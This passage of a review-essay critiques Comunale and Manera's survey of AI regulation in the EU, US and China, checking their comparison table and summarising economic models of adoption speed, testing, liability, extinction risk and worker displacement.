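The review also mentions China's earlier rules only in passing, even though the Interim Measures depend on them. The duty to file algorithms comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, and the duty to label generated images and video comes from rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023. China therefore had binding rules on algorithms two years before the European Parliament's vote, though Comunale and Manera call the EU "one of the first movers". China's data security and personal information laws took effect in 2021, and Article 1 of the Interim Measures names them as part of its legal basis, but the review's appendix describes them as proposals.

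China has since added to these rules. In September 2025 it began requiring visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in file metadata. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a website or app, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt.

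### The summary table

Comunale and Manera condense the comparison into a single table, which their appendix explains. In words, it looks like this:

| | EU: AI Act | US: executive order | China: Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Ex-ante risk assessment | Guidelines and priorities, left to agencies | Design and content rules, ex-post liability |
| Scope | AI uses and general-purpose models | AI broadly, including dual-use models | Public generative AI services |
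| Competition | Refers to general competition law | Covered | Covered |
| Privacy | Covered, building on general data law | Covered | Covered |
| Copyright | Covered for general-purpose models | Covered, through a study and recommendations | No direct provisions |
| Military and national security | Excludes purely military and security systems | Covered | No military rules, but protects national security |
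| Ethics and bias | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Financial stability | Mostly relies on existing financial law | Cybersecurity only | No direct provisions |

The table makes the three documents look more alike than they are, because it records whether a document mentions a subject, not what it requires. For example, all three cover privacy, but the American order called for agencies to encourage privacy-protecting technology, while China's measures bar companies from illegally passing users' inputs to others. The American order covers the most subjects in the table, although it placed the fewest binding duties on companies. The table also doesn't show that national security includes cyberattacks and biological weapons in the American order but political speech in China's measures.

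The copyright row also conflicts with the review's main text, where Comunale and Manera write that only the US order mentions copyright explicitly. A few pages later, they list compliance with EU copyright law among the duties of general-purpose model providers. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that providers need permission to mine works whose rights holders have opted out of data mining. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) says the providers' obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office issued a template for summarizing training content that July.

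The entry for China is wrong too. Article 7 of the Interim Measures forbids providers to infringe intellectual property rights when they train models, and Article 4 contains a more general duty to respect those rights. Comunale and Manera's claim that none of the three documents settles who owns AI-generated work is better supported.

The American and Chinese rulings on copyright in AI-generated images are compatible, although Comunale and Manera suggest that the courts disagree. A US judge ruled in 2023 that copyright requires a human author. Later that year, a Beijing court protected images that a person had made with AI, but by Comunale and Manera's own account it did so because the images reflected a human's original intellectual work. The US judge did not have to decide how much human input would be enough, because the image's owner had named the machine as its author.

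Comunale and Manera state in a note that the table leaves out US state law. This omission matters more for the US than it would for a country that regulates mainly at the national level. Illinois, for example, had required employers since 2020 to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. That law was narrow, but unlike most of Biden's order, it bound private employers.

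The review deals more briefly with four other countries. The UK preferred to apply general principles to each area of use and did not plan to legislate immediately. Brazil was considering a law similar to the EU's that would also make developers liable for damage. India had no specific AI law, and Japan favoured voluntary guidelines. Brazil's Senate approved a version of its bill in December 2024. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use, and sets no fines.

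## Economic models of regulation and the paper's policy conclusions

The EU, the US and China chose different tools for regulating AI, and economists have begun to model which tools work best. Comunale and Manera cover this small literature in just under two pages, summarising three formal models and one legal argument for liability.

### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that makes firms more productive but could cause a disaster. Nobody knows at first how likely the disaster is. If it happens, the damage is proportional to what firms produce with the technology, so a more transformative technology can also do more harm. In the model, society does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up if the danger turns out to be small.

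Without taxes or rules, firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage it may cause. Suppose a firm can produce goods worth 100 with the old technology or 110 with the new one, and a disaster would cost half of the new output, or 55. Switching is good for society only if the chance of disaster is below about 18% (10/55). If the firm would pay just a fifth of the damage, it gains from switching at any chance below about 91% (10/11). Acemoglu and Lensman would correct firms' incentives with a tax in each sector, which would slow adoption. Their second choice is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, when people should know more about the risks.

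The case for waiting depends on how people learn. Comunale and Manera write that people learn as firms adopt the technology. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles write in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that knowledge in Acemoglu and Lensman's model arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They also cite a 2024 paper by Joshua Gans in which people learn by using AI, which can justify faster adoption if society can reverse it. For example, if problems with medical AI can only be discovered in hospitals, regulators would learn little about them by banning AI there until 2030.

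### Testing, approval and liability

Comunale and Manera reviewed the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, which reached a different conclusion from the current version. It models a developer who chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its side effects harder to predict. The developer charges users the full value of the product but suffers from the side effects only as much as any one household does. With 1,000 households, the total harm to society, including the developer, is 1,001 times the harm the developer takes into account.

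If the developer can't test the algorithm before releasing it to everyone, a cap on novelty solves the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this cap to the EU's ban on unacceptable risks. If the developer can first test on a small group, a cap is no longer enough, and neither is the popular proposal to approve only algorithms that pass the test. Approval keeps the worst algorithms off the market, but the developer still ignores almost all the harm from those that pass, so it takes too many risks when designing them.

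Making the developer pay for all the harm would fix this, because its profit would then match the net benefit to society. But companies can't pay more than they have. If the law caps payments at the developer's revenue, the developer may release an untested product to everyone at once, since the cap protects it from the worst outcomes. Mandatory testing prevents this. After the test, the developer knows how much harm the product does and has no reason to release one whose damages would use up all the revenue. Testing plus capped liability therefore comes close to the ideal, though it delays products that are safe enough to release immediately.

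Comunale and Manera report this result correctly, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have since reversed it. By March 2025, their paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommended that a regulator first decide whether a product needs testing, and then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. The 2026 version keeps that recommendation.

Liability fails in the newer model because developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose a product would earn €50 million and society expects it to cause €100 million of damage. A developer who expects only €20 million of damage will release it, even if the law makes the company pay for all the damage. A tax based on expected damage could correct for this, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to expect more damage than they do.

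The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the main model in the 2026 version starts with an existing algorithm. The original objection to approval, that the developer would make the algorithm too novel, therefore doesn't arise. A regulator who worries about both reckless design and wishful thinking may want to combine approval with liability.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real case of a company voluntarily testing for social harm. Developers in their economic model also test voluntarily, but they start with more users than would be best for society.

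### Liability instead of risk classes

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, argue from law and economics, without a formal model, that the AI Act's risk classes are poorly suited to AI. The draft they examined required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which they consider incompatible with basic statistics. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". They also doubt that human supervision would work, because people can check only a sample of what a large system does and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in that sample.

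They would instead assign liability according to how a company uses a system and what causes the system's errors. If a car park uses cameras to read number plates and the country changes its plates, the developer should update the system and would be liable if it didn't. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator would be liable. A chatbot needs constant updating and learns from its users, so the developer and the company that offers it should share liability when people manipulate it.

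Comunale and Manera describe the proposal by Kretschmer and colleagues as a "full liability approach", which goes a little too far. Kretschmer and colleagues want to replace the high-risk category with a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful results quickly, but they accept that society may still ban some systems outright.

The EU had two liability proposals at the time. One extended strict liability for defective products to software and AI, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault. It became law in October 2024 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The other would have made fault easier to prove, by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume that a provider's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the second proposal. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*,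 a commentary from a Washington think tank, warns that Europe could end up with high compliance costs, weak redress for many victims and liability rules that differ by country.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a starker question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023): how long should society use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone? Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate *g* and brings a yearly risk δ of extinction. If society uses it for *T* years, expected welfare in a simple version of the model is:

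*W* = e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

The first term is the chance of surviving, and the second is the utility, *u*, that survivors get from their higher consumption. For the survivors, one more year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), the value of the extra consumption. It costs δ × *u*(*c*), the risk of losing everything. Society should stop when the two are equal, which means when:

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ

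The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose.

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, *g*/δ is 10, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose it is worth six times today. If utility is logarithmic, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, the value of life rises by 1 whenever the logarithm of consumption does. It has to rise by 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. Higher risk aversion shortens this dramatically:

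| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

The answer is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/δ is 5, which is already below today's value of life, so society should never start.

Comunale and Manera add that, in Jones's model, it is optimal to use AI for longer if it also extends life expectancy. People then weigh the risk to life against longer lives as well as higher income. In that case, caring more about the future makes people use AI more, whereas it makes them use AI less if AI brings only growth.

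### Policies for displaced workers

Comunale and Manera first consider training for workers whom AI displaces. They cite OECD work that recommends employers train more workers, not only those who look vulnerable now, and that stresses skills such as creative problem solving and critical thinking. Evidence from India is less encouraging, since Copestake and colleagues found less demand for analytical and complex communication skills in the job adverts of establishments hiring for AI.

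Comunale and Manera cite a 2020 study by Manera, Acemoglu and Restrepo, which argues that low taxes on capital lead firms to automate more than is good for society. Suppose a worker costs $100 in wages plus $25 in tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $110 plus $5 in tax. The firm saves $10 by buying the machine, even though the machine costs more before tax. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson later proposed equal tax rates on labour and on the ownership of equipment and algorithms.

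In a 2021 IMF paper, Andrew Berg and colleagues found that a robot tax lowers output in the long run but can spread the gains from automation more widely. In 2024 Berg and a different team, which included Comunale, compared ways for governments to support the economy. In an economy with "robot" capital, a broad category that includes AI and computers, education spending did the most good, followed by infrastructure spending and then corporate tax cuts. Education spending did the least good of the three in an economy without robot capital.

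Both authors were therefore reviewing some of their own work, which is clear from the citations but not stated in the text. A bigger problem is that both Berg papers assume machines replace low-skilled workers. Education presumably helps in such a model because it moves people out of the group that machines replace. AI also affects much skilled work, so the result may not hold for AI. Comunale and Manera do mention the assumption when they discuss the 2024 paper.

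### Whether research and policy are disconnected

Second, Comunale and Manera find that economists have mostly studied jobs and productivity, while binding rules mostly concern ethics, bias, privacy and safety. They argue that these subjects largely fall outside economics.

Comunale and Manera's own account of the law doesn't quite fit this finding. They write earlier that regulations "primarily addressed monopoly, ethical, and privacy risks". Monopoly is one of the oldest subjects in economics, but they leave it off the list when they state the finding. Privacy and bias aren't really outside economics either. They explain the privacy problem with Acemoglu's work on the price of data, and one of their main examples of bias depends on the price of advertising to women.

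A narrower version of the finding is better supported. Comunale and Manera say that, to their knowledge, economists had not tested empirically how AI affects market concentration, supply chains or the incentive to create content. They cite a partial exception from Babina and colleagues, who found that growth from AI was stronger among large firms and in concentrated industries. The claim about content looks stronger, because they found no work on whether people write or draw less when AI can learn from what they publish.

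Research has since moved closer to regulators' concerns. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent papers on the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision, and on liability for catastrophic harm. Much of this work appears theoretical, so it can help regulators choose between tools but doesn't measure how well their existing rules work.

### Why rules differ and what they cost

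The third finding is that rules differ because governments want to be first with the technology and fear that strict rules will drive investment away. Comunale and Manera cite Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who warned in 2019 of a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their standards to attract AI companies.

Politicians talk about being first in AI, but that ambition doesn't always lead to lax rules. At the time of Britain's AI safety summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said that "when it comes to AI, America is a global leader", as Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023) reports. *Regulate or stagnate*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, interprets American deregulation as a likely attempt to keep that dominance. China also wants to lead in AI, yet it wrote binding rules early.

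There is less evidence that strict rules drive companies away. CEPA warns that European developers "might flee" to countries with simpler rules, but this is only a prediction. Moving would also achieve little unless a company gave up its European customers, because the AI Act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU. Companies seem more likely to delay products in Europe, which CEPA also predicts. They may have other reasons to prefer the US. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* (2026) faults the EU for doing too little about access to capital, computing power, data and talent.

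In Misch and colleagues' preferred scenario, AI raises European productivity by about 1.1% over five years. They find that regulation could reduce the gains by over 30% if it halved AI exposure in the tasks, occupations and sectors it affects. Applied to that scenario, a 30% reduction is about a third of a percentage point.

Misch and colleagues assumed the halving as a middle ground between rules that block AI completely and rules that have no effect. They use Acemoglu's multiplication, so the loss shrinks in proportion. If rules cut exposure by a quarter instead of a half, Europe would lose a little over 15% of the gains. The estimate also covers much more than AI law, including data privacy laws and national licensing rules for occupations, so repealing the AI Act would recover only part of the loss. They also caution that they have not done a full cost-benefit analysis, so their figures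 can't show whether the rules are worth having.

Survey evidence is mixed on how much regulation hinders AI adoption. Misch and colleagues cite a German survey in which firms named regulation as the most important barrier to AI, but in Cette and colleagues' EU data, the link between legal worries and low adoption weakened over time.

### Cooperation and timing

Comunale and Manera conclude that governments should cooperate more closely. In the early version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro and colleagues find that national regulators can reach the best outcome on their own if an AI system harms only people in the country that uses it. Regulators generally need to cooperate when harm crosses borders or when countries compete on tax. The argument for cooperation is therefore much stronger for security and financial stability than for bias, since a cyberattack can spread to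 other countries while a biased hiring tool mostly hurts local applicants.

Comunale and Manera list many international efforts, including three that are not binding. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and 46 countries had endorsed them by the time of the review. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Days later, 28 governments, including those of the US and China, signed a declaration on AI safety with the EU at Bletchley Park in Britain.

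Since then, governments have added meetings and institutions faster than obligations. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the US and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris in February 2025. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, somewhat like the UN's climate panel. The review noted that the G7 code shared several measures with both the AI Act and Biden's order. The US and Europe have probably moved further apart since the review, and ECFR now describes a lack of transatlantic consensus on governing AI.

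Comunale and Manera also worry that laws may be obsolete by the time they take effect. The AI Act's history partly supports this concern. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared before legislators had finished. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, the EU's member states and its Parliament each responded by proposing new categories for models with many uses. On the current schedule, the last duties for high-risk systems will apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

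Some rules go out of date faster than others, though. A rule against discrimination in recruitment makes as much sense for a 2026 model as for one from 2021, but a threshold based on the number of calculations used in training can date quickly, because developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power. Comunale and Manera suggest that flexible definitions and self-regulation could help. But Biden's order was flexible, and his successor cancelled it within 15 months. Self-regulation has the problem that Guerreiro and colleagues model, in which companies are too careless because most of the harm falls on other people.

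Comunale and Manera end by warning about governments that keep their rules lax to gain from AI. If the gamble fails and serious dangers spread across borders, they write, "there will be no time left for belated international cooperation". This warning is convincing for sudden, irreversible harm, such as the extinction in Jones's model, but less so for harm that builds up slowly, such as market concentration, because governments can still act after the first damage. Comunale and Manera don't estimate how likely sudden, irreversible harm is, though in the example based on Jones's model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changed the answer from using AI for up to 40 years to not using it at all.
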